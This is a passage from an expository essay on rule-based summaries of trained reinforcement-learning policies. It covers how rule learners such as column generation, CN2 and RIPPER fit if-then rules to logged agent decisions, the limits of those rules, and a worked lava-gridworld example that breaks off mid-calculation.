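# Rule-Based Summaries of Reinforcement-Learning Policies: What They Capture and What They Miss

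## What a rule-based policy summary is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A rule-based policy summary is a short list of if-then statements describing how a trained agent behaves, for instance "if lava is directly ahead, the agent turns". People write these summaries because the agent usually chooses its actions with a neural network, which nobody can read. Even simple tasks can involve large networks. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, the agent receives only the position and velocity of a small car and picks one of three actions. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues needed 134,656 weights for it in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023), counting the second network that their training method keeps beside the first.

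The idea took its present form in a 2022 workshop paper, *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*. In it, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues fitted rules to the logged decisions of an agent in a small environment with lava and walls. They warned that summaries of an agent's whole behaviour can miss the nuance of particular decisions. How much such a summary misses depends first on what the log contains.

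### One agent in a small grid

Picture a grid of five squares by five with a wall around it, the kind of world that McCarthy and colleagues used. The agent stands on one square and faces one of four directions. At each step it receives an observation, in this case a picture of the whole grid, and takes an action: forward, turn left or turn right. The environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. An ordinary step earns 0. Stepping into lava earns −1 and ends the run. Reaching the goal earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.9 that shrinks as the route grows longer than the shortest one. A run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward collected in it. (Many training methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. At a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, in an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*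 (2024). For a grid this small the plain total will do.)

An agent's policy is a function from what the agent observes to the action it takes. The notation π(s) = a means that under policy π, the agent takes action a in state s. Some policies give probabilities over actions instead of a single action.

In one episode, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, facing right. The goal is in the top right corner, and the fourth square of the bottom row is lava. A well-trained agent goes forward twice, turns left in front of the lava, goes forward four times to the wall, turns right, and goes forward twice to the goal. This route takes ten actions, the fewest possible, so the return is 1.9. The sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory, and each recorded situation together with the action taken in it is a state-action pair. This trajectory has ten pairs.

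Excluding the lava and the goal, the agent can stand on 23 squares and face four ways, which gives 92 possible states. If it always starts in the same corner of the same grid and always acts the same way, ten of those states each make up a tenth of its experience and the other 82 never occur. A policy's visit distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy acts. The theoretical literature calls the version that counts state-action pairs an occupancy measure. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) describes it as a long-run visitation frequency, while *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a variant in which later visits count for less. A log of the agent's behavior is a sample from the visit distribution, so in this example it contains no data on the 82 states the agent never visits.

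### The summary and its neighbours

To make a rule-based summary, a researcher runs the trained policy, logs the state-action pairs, and describes each state with a fixed list of predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "lava is directly ahead" or "the square to the left is empty". The summary is a small set of rules that use these predicates to predict the agent's action, chosen to match as many of the logged actions as a set of its size can. It is post-hoc, meaning it is made after training and doesn't change the agent, and global, meaning it is meant to cover all of the agent's behaviour. A simpler model fitted in this way to imitate the agent's decisions is called a surrogate.

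The usual form is disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an unordered collection of rules, each a conjunction of conditions, that gives a positive answer if any rule holds. For the ten pairs above, a very short set is enough: turn if lava is directly ahead OR a wall is directly ahead, and otherwise go forward. This correctly predicts whether the policy turns or goes forward in all ten pairs. Adding "left at lava, right at a wall" also reproduces the direction of the turns, although that addition probably wouldn't hold on another grid.

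The goal also appears nowhere in these rules, although the agent was trained to reach it. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for extracting rules from agents with continuous actions, makes the general point that post-hoc surrogates link individual states to actions and leave out long-term behaviour.

A summary does not have to cover every state. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) treat their rules as a partial surrogate for the policy, and they mine rules about both what an agent does and what it avoids. For example, one rule is that a Pac-Man agent avoids trying to go north when there is a wall to the north.

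Several other approaches have similar names. With an inherently interpretable policy, the agent runs the readable rules themselves, so there is only one model. A local explanation covers one decision in one state, for example by finding a change to the state that would have changed the action. A clip-based summary shows selected stretches of behaviour; *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, selects diverse trajectories instead of approximating the policy. A state graph groups similar states into nodes and uses arrows to show how the agent moves between them.

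The terminology is not settled. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024, uses "policy summary" mostly for collections of state-action sequences or critical states, and classifies fitted rule sets as surrogate models. It lists 2 works with rule surrogates and 17 with decision trees. Every path from the root of a tree to a leaf is itself an if-then rule, so trees are also rule sets, and much of what researchers know about rule summaries comes from studying them.

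A global rule set can also give local explanations, since a reader can look up which rule applies in a given state and use it to explain that decision. Saulières notes that with surrogates, the explanation of a single action follows from the model of the whole policy. If that model is wrong in a given state, the explanation of the action there will be wrong too.

### Three readings of a rule

The rule "if lava is directly ahead, turn" can be read in three ways. The descriptive reading is that this agent usually turns when lava is ahead. The causal reading adds that the agent turns *because* lava is ahead. The prescriptive reading is that an agent ought to turn when lava is ahead. People switch between these readings without noticing, but seeing the behavior in a log is evidence only for the descriptive one.

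The descriptive claim of a rule "if X, do A" is that Pr(π(s) = A | X(s)) is high when states s come from the visit distribution. This probability can be estimated directly by counting. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) stays close to this reading by attaching to each rule the number of times its condition and action occurred together. Predicting what the agent will do next also requires the coming states to resemble the logged ones. The same paper needs a separate approximation step for states that match no rule, either because the condition was too rare to keep or because it never appeared in the log.

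The ten pairs do not establish the causal claim. The agent turned left when lava was in front of it, but it was also on the third square of the bottom row, so a policy that had only memorised "turn left on the third square" would produce the same log. Logging many different grids would rule out that explanation, but the agent could still be responding to some other feature that always accompanies lava. In the study by McCarthy and colleagues, the network received pixels as input, not "lava ahead", so at best it computed something that coincides with the predicate.

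This problem arises in practice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that its own model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. The similar outputs were therefore not evidence that the two models used the same method. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond those correlations.

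An agent in a simulator is easier to test than COMPAS was. One can move the lava, leave everything else in place and see whether the agent still turns. This takes a new experiment, because the log doesn't contain the result. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) counts constructing new scenarios for a trained policy among the ordinary post-hoc techniques.

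A rule gives even less support to the prescriptive claim that the agent should act as the rule describes. An agent that walked into lava every time would yield the rule "if lava is ahead, go forward", with perfect agreement. Turning is the right choice because of the reward of −1, which the rule learner never sees, and because of what would have happened had the agent gone forward, which nobody recorded. McCarthy and colleagues nonetheless call the rules for lava and walls ones "that the agent should always follow" and propose feeding them back as constraints. That may be good advice for lava, but its support comes from knowing what lava does. For a less obvious rule, one would have to test the advice, as Tappler and colleagues do when they enforce generalised versions of their rules and check whether the reward goes up.

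### Whether to explain a black box at all

Rudin's essay is better known for its broader claim that nobody should fit explanations to black boxes when the stakes are high, as in criminal justice and medicine. Rudin argues, roughly, that an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, so any explanation distinct from the black box must be wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and users who cannot tell which ones can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Even near-perfect agreement would not show that the two use the same features. Rudin therefore suggests replacing the term "explanation" with "summaries of predictions", which is close to the word McCarthy and colleagues chose for their title.

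Even if a tenth of a summary's explanations are wrong, the rest still seem useful if the errors cluster in situations one can name. If the errors could be anywhere, none of the explanations can be trusted. Whether the black box deserves trust is partly a separate question, because one can measure an agent's return without explaining any of its decisions.

Rudin also argues that black boxes offer little benefit, because simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms Rudin tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The theoretical support comes from the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that fit the data about equally well. When that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

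McCarthy and colleagues take the opposite view, though they do not cite Rudin. They expect interpretability to reduce performance in some cases, and they point to earlier work in which turning agents into decision trees or short programs made them perform worse. They say performance arguably comes first where safety is a concern. A post-hoc summary leaves the policy unchanged, so it does not reduce the agent's performance.

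That reply is correct, but even a badly wrong summary leaves the return unchanged. To argue that a summary is useful and not just harmless, people who hold this view must assume that it is accurate in the states where somebody will rely on it. They must also assume that the performance gap is real, since otherwise there is no advantage to protect. The return is also no longer guaranteed to stay the same once anyone feeds the rules back into the agent as constraints.

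Rudin's position requires that a simple policy with a comparable return exists and that people can find it. Rudin grants that the search is computationally hard and takes domain expertise. Reinforcement learning makes the search harder. The Rashomon argument concerns a given set of data, but an agent gathers its own data as it learns, and the reward for an action may arrive long afterwards. Rudin and colleagues conceded in 2021 that they knew of no general, well-performing interpretable method for deep reinforcement learning.

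Both sides also need good predicates. McCarthy and colleagues count this in their favour, since an interpretable policy would depend on hand-made features anyway. I think it supports the other side at least as much, because someone who already has "lava is directly ahead" as an input has done a good part of the work of building a readable policy.

Later evidence does not settle how large the gap is for any given task. Engelhardt and colleagues extracted shallow trees that matched or beat their teacher networks in six of seven control tasks, and they propose running the tree in place of the network. However, they could not grow such trees without a network to learn from, and none of the tasks had more than eight inputs. Where the replacement works, the rules are the actual causes of the agent's actions. The agent turns at lava only because a rule specifies that action, though whether it should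 turn still depends on the effects of lava.

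## How recorded decisions are turned into rules

After running the trained agent and logging its state-action pairs, a researcher works only from the log. The researcher translates each state into predicates, fits a rule learner, simplifies the result and prints it. The learner works on a table with one row per decision, containing a yes or no for each predicate and the action in the last column. The same log can yield quite different rules, depending on which predicates the researcher chooses, which algorithm fits the rules and how long they are allowed to be.

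A rule set in disjunctive normal form gives only a yes-or-no result, but most agents have more than two actions. One solution is to fit a separate rule set for each action against all the others, but then a state can match the rules for two actions or for none. McCarthy and colleagues instead split the choice into two steps, first deciding between moving forward and turning, and then, for turns, between left and right.

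Each question also has a default answer. A demonstration notebook for the toolkit they used, *feature binarizer from trees*, prints its rules under the line "Predict Y=1 if ANY of the following rules are satisfied, otherwise Y=0". If Y=1 stands for turning, no rule describes going forward, which is predicted whenever none of the turning rules is satisfied.

### Where the predicates come from

Someone has to choose the predicates before the learner starts, and the rules can use only those predicates. For a small grid, people can write them by hand. McCarthy and colleagues read from the simulator whether each square in a three-by-two block in front of the agent held lava, wall, goal or nothing. Six squares with four possible contents each make 24 predicates.

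Anyone who writes the list of predicates by hand assumes they know what the agent's decisions depend on. If the agent steers towards a goal outside the block, two states can have the same predicate values but different actions, and no rule based on those predicates can be right about both.

Numerical features such as speed need thresholds. McCarthy and colleagues took their method from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). That paper used deciles as thresholds, the nine values that divide the recorded data into ten equal parts. Each threshold gives two predicates, "at most" and "more than", so a single feature becomes 18 columns.

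Quantiles like these put most of the thresholds where the agent spends most of its time, which helps only if the agent's decisions change there. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* adds that when many values are close to a threshold, nearly identical states end up on opposite sides of it.

The alternative in that paper is to derive the thresholds from the recorded actions. For each feature, a small decision tree learns to predict the action from that feature alone, and the values at which the tree splits become the thresholds. This assumes that each feature is informative by itself. Suppose an agent turns when its column equals the goal's column. Neither column number predicts the turn on its own, so the splits would fall in more or less arbitrary places. A person who noticed this relation could fix the problem with one hand-written predicate, "same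 column as the goal".

### Ten decisions fitted by hand

Consider ten invented decisions from several small grids, with four predicates and a single question, whether the agent turns.

| Pair | Lava ahead | Wall ahead | Goal to the right | Left square empty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes | turn |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | turn |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no | turn |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes | turn |
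| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | turn |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | turn |
| 7 | no | no | no | yes | forward |
| 8 | no | no | no | yes | forward |
| 9 | no | yes | no | no | forward |
| 10 | no | no | no | yes | forward |

Pair 9 is a blunder. The agent faces a wall, has no free square on its left, and walks into the wall.

Dash and colleagues limit the length of a rule set, counting 1 for each clause plus 1 for each condition in it, so "lava ahead" counts as 2 and "wall ahead AND left square empty" counts as 3. With only four predicates and no negations, one can find the best rule set for every limit by trying all possible rule sets.

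| Budget | Turn if | Wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | lava ahead OR goal to the right OR (wall ahead AND left square empty) | none |
| 6 | lava ahead OR wall ahead OR goal to the right; the set for budget 5 does equally well | 9 |
| 5 | lava ahead OR (wall ahead AND left square empty) | 6 |
| 4 | lava ahead OR wall ahead | 6, 9 |
| 4 | lava ahead OR goal to the right | 4, 5 |
| 2 or 3 | lava ahead | 4, 5, 6 |

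With a budget of 5, the summary no longer includes the goal, because the log contains only one turn towards a goal. With a budget of 4, two rule sets tie on the number of errors, and a computer would print only one of them. One describes an agent that avoids obstacles, and the other describes an agent that avoids lava and heads for the goal.

The rule set with no errors may not be the best summary, because it includes an extra condition to cover the blunder in pair 9. A reader looking for faults would want that condition, but one interested in the agent's general habits might prefer the simpler "wall ahead".

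### The integer program

Trying every rule set quickly becomes impossible as the number of predicates grows. A clause either includes or omits each predicate, so 24 predicates allow almost 17 million clauses even without negations, and a rule set can combine any of them. Dash and colleagues therefore wrote the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the variables must be whole numbers.

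Let P be the set of pairs in which the agent turned and Z the set in which it went forward. K is the set of all possible clauses, and Kᵢ contains the clauses that are true of pair i. The variable wₖ is 1 if clause k goes into the rule set and 0 if not. The variable ξᵢ is 1 if the rule set misses turn i. The cost of clause k is cₖ, which is 1 plus its number of conditions, and C is the budget. The program is:

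```
minimise     Σ(i in P) ξᵢ  +  Σ(i in Z) Σ(k in Kᵢ) wₖ

subject to   ξᵢ + Σ(k in Kᵢ) wₖ ≥ 1     for every i in P
             Σ(k in K) cₖ wₖ ≤ C
             wₖ is 0 or 1               for every k in K
```

The first sum counts missed turns. The second adds 1 each time a chosen clause wrongly fits a forward pair. A forward pair that fits two clauses therefore counts twice, because both clauses would have to be removed to correct the prediction. Dash and colleagues call the total the Hamming loss. The first constraint requires each turn either to fit a chosen clause or to count as missed, and the second keeps the rule set within the budget.

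Tic-tac-toe shows what the budget does when the true rules are known. The player with crosses wins by filling one of eight lines. Each line is a clause with three conditions and uses 4 units of the budget, so the complete rule uses 32. On a dataset of finished games, Dash and colleagues report that the learned rules used an average of 32.0 units and were 100% accurate. With a budget below 32, the method would have had to leave out a line.

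In *Model explanations via column generation*, Nair tried the method on the same game and recovered almost all the rules, except for the diagonals. Nair, also a co-author of the paper by McCarthy and colleagues, warns that the clauses are sensitive to C, and that C is hard to set without a way to validate the rules. The method also does not correct for unequal classes, so an agent that goes forward nine times out of ten gives the learner few examples of turning. Rebalancing the sample can help, but the rules then no longer reflect how often the agent takes each action.

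### How column generation finds clauses

Column generation is a standard technique for programs with too many variables to list. It starts with a handful of clauses and adds others only when they can improve the solution.

The first step lets each wₖ be a fraction, so the program can include, for example, two thirds of a clause. This relaxed program is much easier to solve. Its solution also gives a dual value for each constraint. The dual value μᵢ is roughly how much the loss would fall if turn i no longer needed explaining, and λ is how much it would fall for one more unit of budget.

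These prices make it possible to judge a clause that is not yet in the program. Let δᵢ be 1 if the clause is true of pair i, and let c be its cost. Its reduced cost is:

```
Σ(i in Z) δᵢ  −  Σ(i in P) μᵢ δᵢ  +  λc
```

This is the harm the clause does on forward pairs, minus its benefit on turns, plus the value of the budget it uses. If the result is negative, adding the clause can improve the relaxed solution.

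Finding the clause with the lowest reduced cost is a second, smaller integer program, called the pricing problem. Its variables zⱼ indicate which predicates go into the clause. For every predicate j that is false in turn i, the constraint δᵢ + zⱼ ≤ 1 ensures that the clause is not counted as covering a turn it does not fit. For each forward pair, δᵢ must be at least 1 minus the number of chosen predicates that are false there, which ensures that every false alarm is counted. A last constraint caps the number of conditions in the clause. The computer alternates between the two problems until no clause has a negative reduced cost, then solves the original integer program using only the clauses it has collected.

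The ten pairs, with a budget of 4, make an example small enough to work through by hand. The first rule set contains only the clause "lava ahead", which explains pairs 1 to 3. It uses 2 of the budget, and because some is left over, λ is 0. The missed turns, pairs 4, 5 and 6, each have a dual value of 1, and the first three pairs have a dual value of 0. "Wall ahead AND left square empty" therefore has a reduced cost of −2, because it fits two missed turns and no forward pair. "Goal to the right" has a reduced cost of −1. So does "wall ahead", which fits two missed turns but also gives one false alarm. "Left square empty" has a reduced cost of +1, so it is not added.

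The algorithm adds the three clauses with negative reduced costs and solves the relaxed program again. The best solution uses all of "lava ahead" and two thirds of "wall ahead AND left square empty", which uses up the budget. Its loss is 1/3 each for pairs 4 and 5 plus 1 for pair 6, or 5/3 in total. No other clause now has a negative reduced cost, so the search for clauses ends and 5/3 is a lower bound on the loss of any rule set within the budget. Real rule sets have whole-number losses, so none of them can have a loss below 2. The final step finds one with a loss of 2, which is therefore optimal.

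The method does not always prove that its rule set is the best one. If the computer had added only the best clause in the first round, the final step would have had "lava ahead" and "wall ahead AND left square empty" to choose from. Their combined complexity of 5 is over the limit, so it would have kept "lava ahead" alone, with a loss of 3. The lower bound on the loss would still have been 2, so a better rule set could exist. Closing such gaps in general takes a search that needs much more computation. In practice, Dash and colleagues add every improving clause that the solver returns.

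They also claim optimality only for small datasets, meaning fewer than a couple of thousand samples and a few hundred predicates. For larger datasets, they impose time limits and use a quick heuristic when the solver fails to find a clause. For the largest, they solve the pricing problem on a random subset of samples and predicates. A log of an agent's decisions easily reaches that size, and a uniform random subset tends to leave out the rarest situations.

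Dash and colleagues compared the method with three other recent ones that also trade accuracy against length. They used 15 ordinary classification datasets, none of which came from an agent. The method had the best trade-off throughout on 7 of the datasets, and each of the other three did so on one or two.

### What the AIX360 toolkit runs

McCarthy and colleagues cite those results, but they fitted their rules with a different version of the algorithm, from IBM Research's open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360 (AIX360). *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) calls this version BRCG-light. The published method needs a commercial solver that many users cannot afford, so the toolkit replaces both whole-number steps with beam search, which builds a clause one condition at a time and keeps only the few most promising candidates at each length. The toolkit's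 documentation, *Directly Interpretable Supervised Explainers*, confirms this and gives a default of five candidates.

Beam search can miss a clause that would improve the rules, so the light version's rules are not proven to be the best for their length. In tests by Arya and colleagues, the light version did worse than the original but better than the older methods. The loss is probably small with a couple of dozen predicates, as in the lava grid, though McCarthy and colleagues did not compare the two versions.

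The other change in the light version is that penalties replace the budget. The program divides the Hamming loss by the number of pairs, then adds a penalty for each clause and another for each condition. AIX360 sets both penalties to 0.001 by default. A clause with one condition then has a total penalty of 0.002, so it must remove errors on more than 0.2% of the log to be included. In a log of 10,000 decisions, that is more than 20 errors. A situation that arises 15 times will not get its own rule at this setting, even if the agent's survival depends on what it does there.

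A penalty also cannot produce every rule set that a budget can. Suppose the two penalties are equal for the ten pairs. The best choice is then the full set, of length 7, for penalties below 0.05, the set of length 5 between 0.05 and about 0.067, and "lava ahead" alone from there to 0.15. Above 0.15, it is best to have no rules. Neither of the two sets of length 4 is ever the best choice, because either the set of length 5 or "lava ahead" alone always scores better. A user who wants a summary of a particular length may therefore find that no penalty produces it. Another open-source implementation, col_gen_estimator, keeps the budget, with a default of 10, and lets the user weight missed cases against false alarms.

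### Covering learners and trees

Older rule learners build a set one rule at a time rather than optimising the whole set at once. They find one good rule, remove the examples it covers, and repeat with what is left, a strategy known as covering or separate-and-conquer. The two best-known learners of this kind are CN2, from 1989, and RIPPER, from 1995.

CN2 builds each rule by beam search. A common score for candidate rules is weighted relative accuracy, which is the share of examples a rule covers times the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the base rate. In the table, 6 of 10 actions are turns, so the base rate is 0.6. "Lava ahead" covers three pairs and is always right, so it scores 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12. "Wall ahead" also covers three but is right only twice, so it scores 0.3 × (0.67 − 0.6) = 0.02. "Goal to the right" is always right but covers only one pair, so it scores 0.04. CN2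 would choose the lava rule first, then "wall ahead AND left square empty", then the goal rule. This is the same set that the integer program selects with a budget of 7.

A covering learner keeps a rule it chose early even if later rules make it unnecessary, so the final set may be larger than necessary. Many covering learners also produce an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones did not. To understand the eighth rule, a reader has to keep in mind that the first seven did not apply. Dash and colleagues cite a user study that measured this extra effort.

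RIPPER grows a rule condition by condition, prunes it back, and then makes several passes over the whole set to improve it. Its accuracy is close to the integer program's. It was about 1 percentage point higher on a dataset of gas sensor readings and about 2 points lower on three others. Its rule sets tend to be longer on large datasets. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, both methods were about 90% accurate, but RIPPER's rules had an average complexity of 56.4, compared with 9.9 for the integer program's. For a summary that a person has to read, that difference matters more than the difference in accuracy. Tappler and colleagues mined rules from game-playing agents by running RIPPER twice for each action, once for taking it and once for avoiding it.

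Rules read off a decision tree are often longer than necessary. A tree grown on the ten pairs in the usual way, always choosing the split that best separates the actions, tests for lava first, then the goal, then the wall, and finally the left square. The paths that end in "turn" are "lava ahead", "no lava ahead AND goal to the right", and "no lava ahead AND no goal to the right AND wall ahead AND left square empty". Under the same scoring, these rules total 10 instead of 7. The extra conditions are accurate. They record the order of the tests and ensure that exactly one rule applies in each state.

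Ordinary trees and rules compare one feature at a time with a threshold, which suits a grid but not every control task. Suppose an agent with two inputs between 0 and 1 brakes whenever their sum exceeds 1. The boundary is diagonal, so ordinary rules can only approximate it with a staircase. If the states are spread evenly, five equal steps misclassify 5% of them, and reducing the error to 1% takes 25 steps. An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so it can represent this boundary exactly with one condition.

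Engelhardt and colleagues extracted trees of this kind, which helps explain why their trees stayed shallow. However, the conditions in such trees are harder to understand. "Position plus velocity exceeds 1" is short, but it adds two different kinds of quantity, and with eight weighted inputs, few readers could picture the states that a condition describes.

### Asking when an agent will do something

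Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, explain a robot's policy by answering specific questions, whereas a global list of rules may cover things nobody asked about. When a person asks the robot "when will you do this?", the program collects the recorded states in which the robot took that action, translates them into predicates with plain-language names, and looks for the shortest expression that describes them. It then puts the result into a fixed sentence template.

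To shorten the expression, the program uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a procedure from electronic circuit design. The algorithm writes each state as a string of ones and zeros and merges strings that differ in one place. In the table's predicate order, the states where the agent turns at lava are 1001 and 1000. They differ only in whether the left square is empty, so that predicate drops out. When no more strings can be merged, the algorithm picks the smallest set of merged strings that covers all the originals.

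The turns at the walls (0101) and towards the goal (0010) cannot merge with anything. A strict answer to "when will you turn?" is therefore clumsy. Its first clause alone is "lava is ahead, no wall is ahead and the goal is not to the right". The answer becomes shorter if the algorithm may count combinations missing from the log as turns whenever that simplifies the rule. It then has the same three clauses as with a budget of 7. But the log contains only 6 of the 16 combinations of the four predicates, so the shorter answer also covers situations for which there is no evidence. Some of these are impossible, like lava and wall on the same square, and others could occur but were not logged.

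The method sets no limit on the length of a description and tolerates no errors, so the description must account for every odd decision. If the predicates are too coarse, two different actions get the same description. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* notes this problem, and also that when an action occurs in every possible state, the expression simplifies to nothing and gives the reader no condition.

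The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* describes as growing exponentially with the number of predicates. Each new predicate doubles the number of combinations. It also triples the number of possible clauses, because a merged string has three options at each place (true, false or dropped). Ten predicates allow 1,024 combinations and 59,049 clauses. The 24 predicates of the lava grid allow about 17 million combinations and 282 billion clauses, although most of them contradict themselves, since a square can contain only one thing. A log may contain few of these combinations, but the merging must include the missing ones to produce a short answer. Choosing the smallest cover at the end is also a hard problem. The same paper replaces the minimisation with clustering, for which the computation grows in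 proportion to the number of predicates.

### When several actions are equally good

All the methods so far assume that each state has one correct label, but often an agent has no preference between actions. On an open grid with the goal in the top right corner, going up and going right are equally good almost everywhere, and a log records whichever the agent happened to choose. A learner that tries to match every entry adds rules just to reproduce these arbitrary choices.

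Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, changed CN2 so that a state can have several acceptable actions. They accept every action whose probability under the policy is at least 90% of the most likely action's. If the agent goes right with probability 0.48 and up with 0.45, the cut-off is 0.432, so a rule that names either action is correct in that state. Each state counts once in the scoring formula, as a success if the rule names an acceptable action and as a failure if not.

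This works only if the probabilities reflect how good the actions are. Coppens and colleagues chose a training algorithm for which this is roughly true. Under other algorithms, two similar probabilities could just mean that the agent has not yet learned which action is better.

The modified version of CN2 was first tested on an open grid of 20 by 20 squares with a patch of mud near the middle. The penalty is 1 for each step and 10 for entering mud. Ordinary CN2, given one of the best actions at random for each square, divided the grid into a patchwork of regions. The modified version needed two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules fit nearly every square, but they lead straight through the mud because the squares that need a different action are too few to affect the score.

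The larger test was a level of a Mario game in which the agent was supposed to collect red coins and avoid green and blue ones. The agent saw a square of 10 by 10 cells, each with one of 24 possible contents, giving 2,400 inputs, and it could press one of five buttons or none. Coppens and colleagues recorded 50 episodes. To keep the rules readable, they used only the cells in the upper right quarter of the view, the part in front of Mario, and left out conditions of the form "is not". Each rule could have at most five conditions and had to cover at least 20 samples.

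The result was an ordered list of ten rules. One of them is to go right if there is a brick in a certain cell and a red coin in front. Seven rules prescribe jumping and three prescribe going right. The ninth is redundant because it and the catch-all tenth rule both prescribe jumping, so a simplification step would have deleted it.

These rules are easy to read, but they earned poor returns when Coppens and colleagues used them to control Mario. Jumping is the best action in most recorded states, so a learner that maximises agreement with the recorded decisions favours it, but Mario has to move right to finish the level. Coppens and colleagues argue that raising the required accuracy would not solve this, because a wrong action may be harmless in one state and ruin the episode in another.

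Their remedy is a second phase in which the original network plays another episode. At each step, the program checks which action the rules would have chosen and which rule produced it. If that action differs from the network's, the program adds the state and the network's action to a training set for that rule. It then adds an equal number of examples that the rule got right and reruns the learner, starting from the old rule. An overly general rule splits into more specific ones beneath it. In the muddy grid, the rule "go right" splits into six, which take the agent around the mud. In the Mario level, the refined rules earned returns similar to the network's over 50 episodes.

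Coppens and colleagues describe this phase as driven by performance, but the steps they list add every disagreement to the training set, harmless or not, and check the return only at the end. The network also stays in control throughout, so the new examples come from situations the network reaches, which may differ from those the rules would reach.

The refinement also makes the rules harder to read. One of the original Mario rules has two conditions and prescribes a jump. A refined rule beneath it has seven conditions and prescribes going right. Four of the seven are "is not" conditions, which the first phase had excluded to keep rules readable. Coppens and colleagues suggest showing the list as a hierarchy, with the ten general rules on top and the refinements below for anyone who wants them. A reader who looks only at the general rules, though, sees a set that could not finish the Mario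 level. The paper does not report how many refined rules there are.

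## A worked example: the lava gridworld

McCarthy and colleagues applied the procedure to a single task, a five-by-five grid with lava, and reported the results in one table. The rules in the table are short and mostly plausible, but the percentages beside them need more careful reading, because the agent contradicted one of the simplest rules 42% of the time.

### The agents and the log

The task originated in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which an agent trains on one map and is tested on a second, where the gap in the lava has shifted by one square. In *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) generated a new grid for every episode, so that an agent has to learn to avoid lava in general rather than memorise its location. The agent starts on one edge of the grid, and the goal is somewhere on the opposite edge. McCarthy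 and colleagues followed this design closely but used a smaller grid and different rewards, and checked that no two grids were identical.

The agent was a Rainbow DQN. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Rainbow combines several later improvements to the DQN. The network's input was a 40-by-40-pixel image of the grid.

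The example uses three agents trained from different random seeds. Each agent ran on 500 new grids, and one set of Boolean Decision Rules was fitted to the pooled logs of all 1,500 episodes. The rules therefore describe three policies at once. If one agent tends to pass lava on the left and another on the right, the pooled logs look like those of a single agent with no preference.

The rule learner's only input was the contents of the three-by-two patch of squares near the agent. The rules refer to squares called "forward", "forward right", "left" and "right", so the patch seems to consist of the agent's own row and the row in front of it. If so, one of the six squares is the agent's own, and the rules don't refer to any squares beyond its immediate neighbours.

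### The rules and their scores

The agents reached the goal in 97.0% of episodes, with a mean return of 1.83 out of a possible 1.9. These are all the rules:

| Prediction | Condition | Agent agreed | Agent disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | lava ahead | 99% | 1% |
| Turn | wall ahead | 58% | 42% |
| Turn right | wall to the left | 88% | 12% |
| Turn right | goal to the right | 100% | 0% |
| Turn right | lava ahead AND lava ahead to the right | 85% | 15% |
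| Turn right | lava ahead AND empty ahead to the right AND empty to the left | 69% | 31% |

The default prediction is "forward" for the first two rules and "left" for the other four, which apply only to turns. The rule "wall to the left" therefore means that when the agent turned with a wall on its left, it turned right 88% of the time. The rule does not measure how often the agent turned there.

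The fifth rule is odd because the agents turned right in 85% of cases with lava both directly ahead and ahead to the right, even though the shorter way around seems to be on the left. The rule doesn't include the reason for this, if there is one.

The forward-or-turn rules had an accuracy of 80% and an F1 score of 62%. The left-or-right rules had 84% and 83%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of predicted turns that were turns, and recall is the share of actual turns that the rules predicted. F1 is useful when one action is much more common than the other. On a log with 70% forward moves, a summary that always predicts forward is 70% accurate, but its F1 for turning is 0 because it never predicts a turn.

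McCarthy and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that the agent follows consistent rules and that their method extracted them. To judge that, one needs a majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the commoner action, and they do not print one. It can be roughly reconstructed, assuming that the 62% is the F1 for turning and that all the figures come from the same pairs. Let T be the share of all pairs that are correctly predicted turns. The errors make up 20% of pairs, so:

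```
F1 = 2T / (2T + 0.20) = 0.62,   which gives   T ≈ 0.16
```

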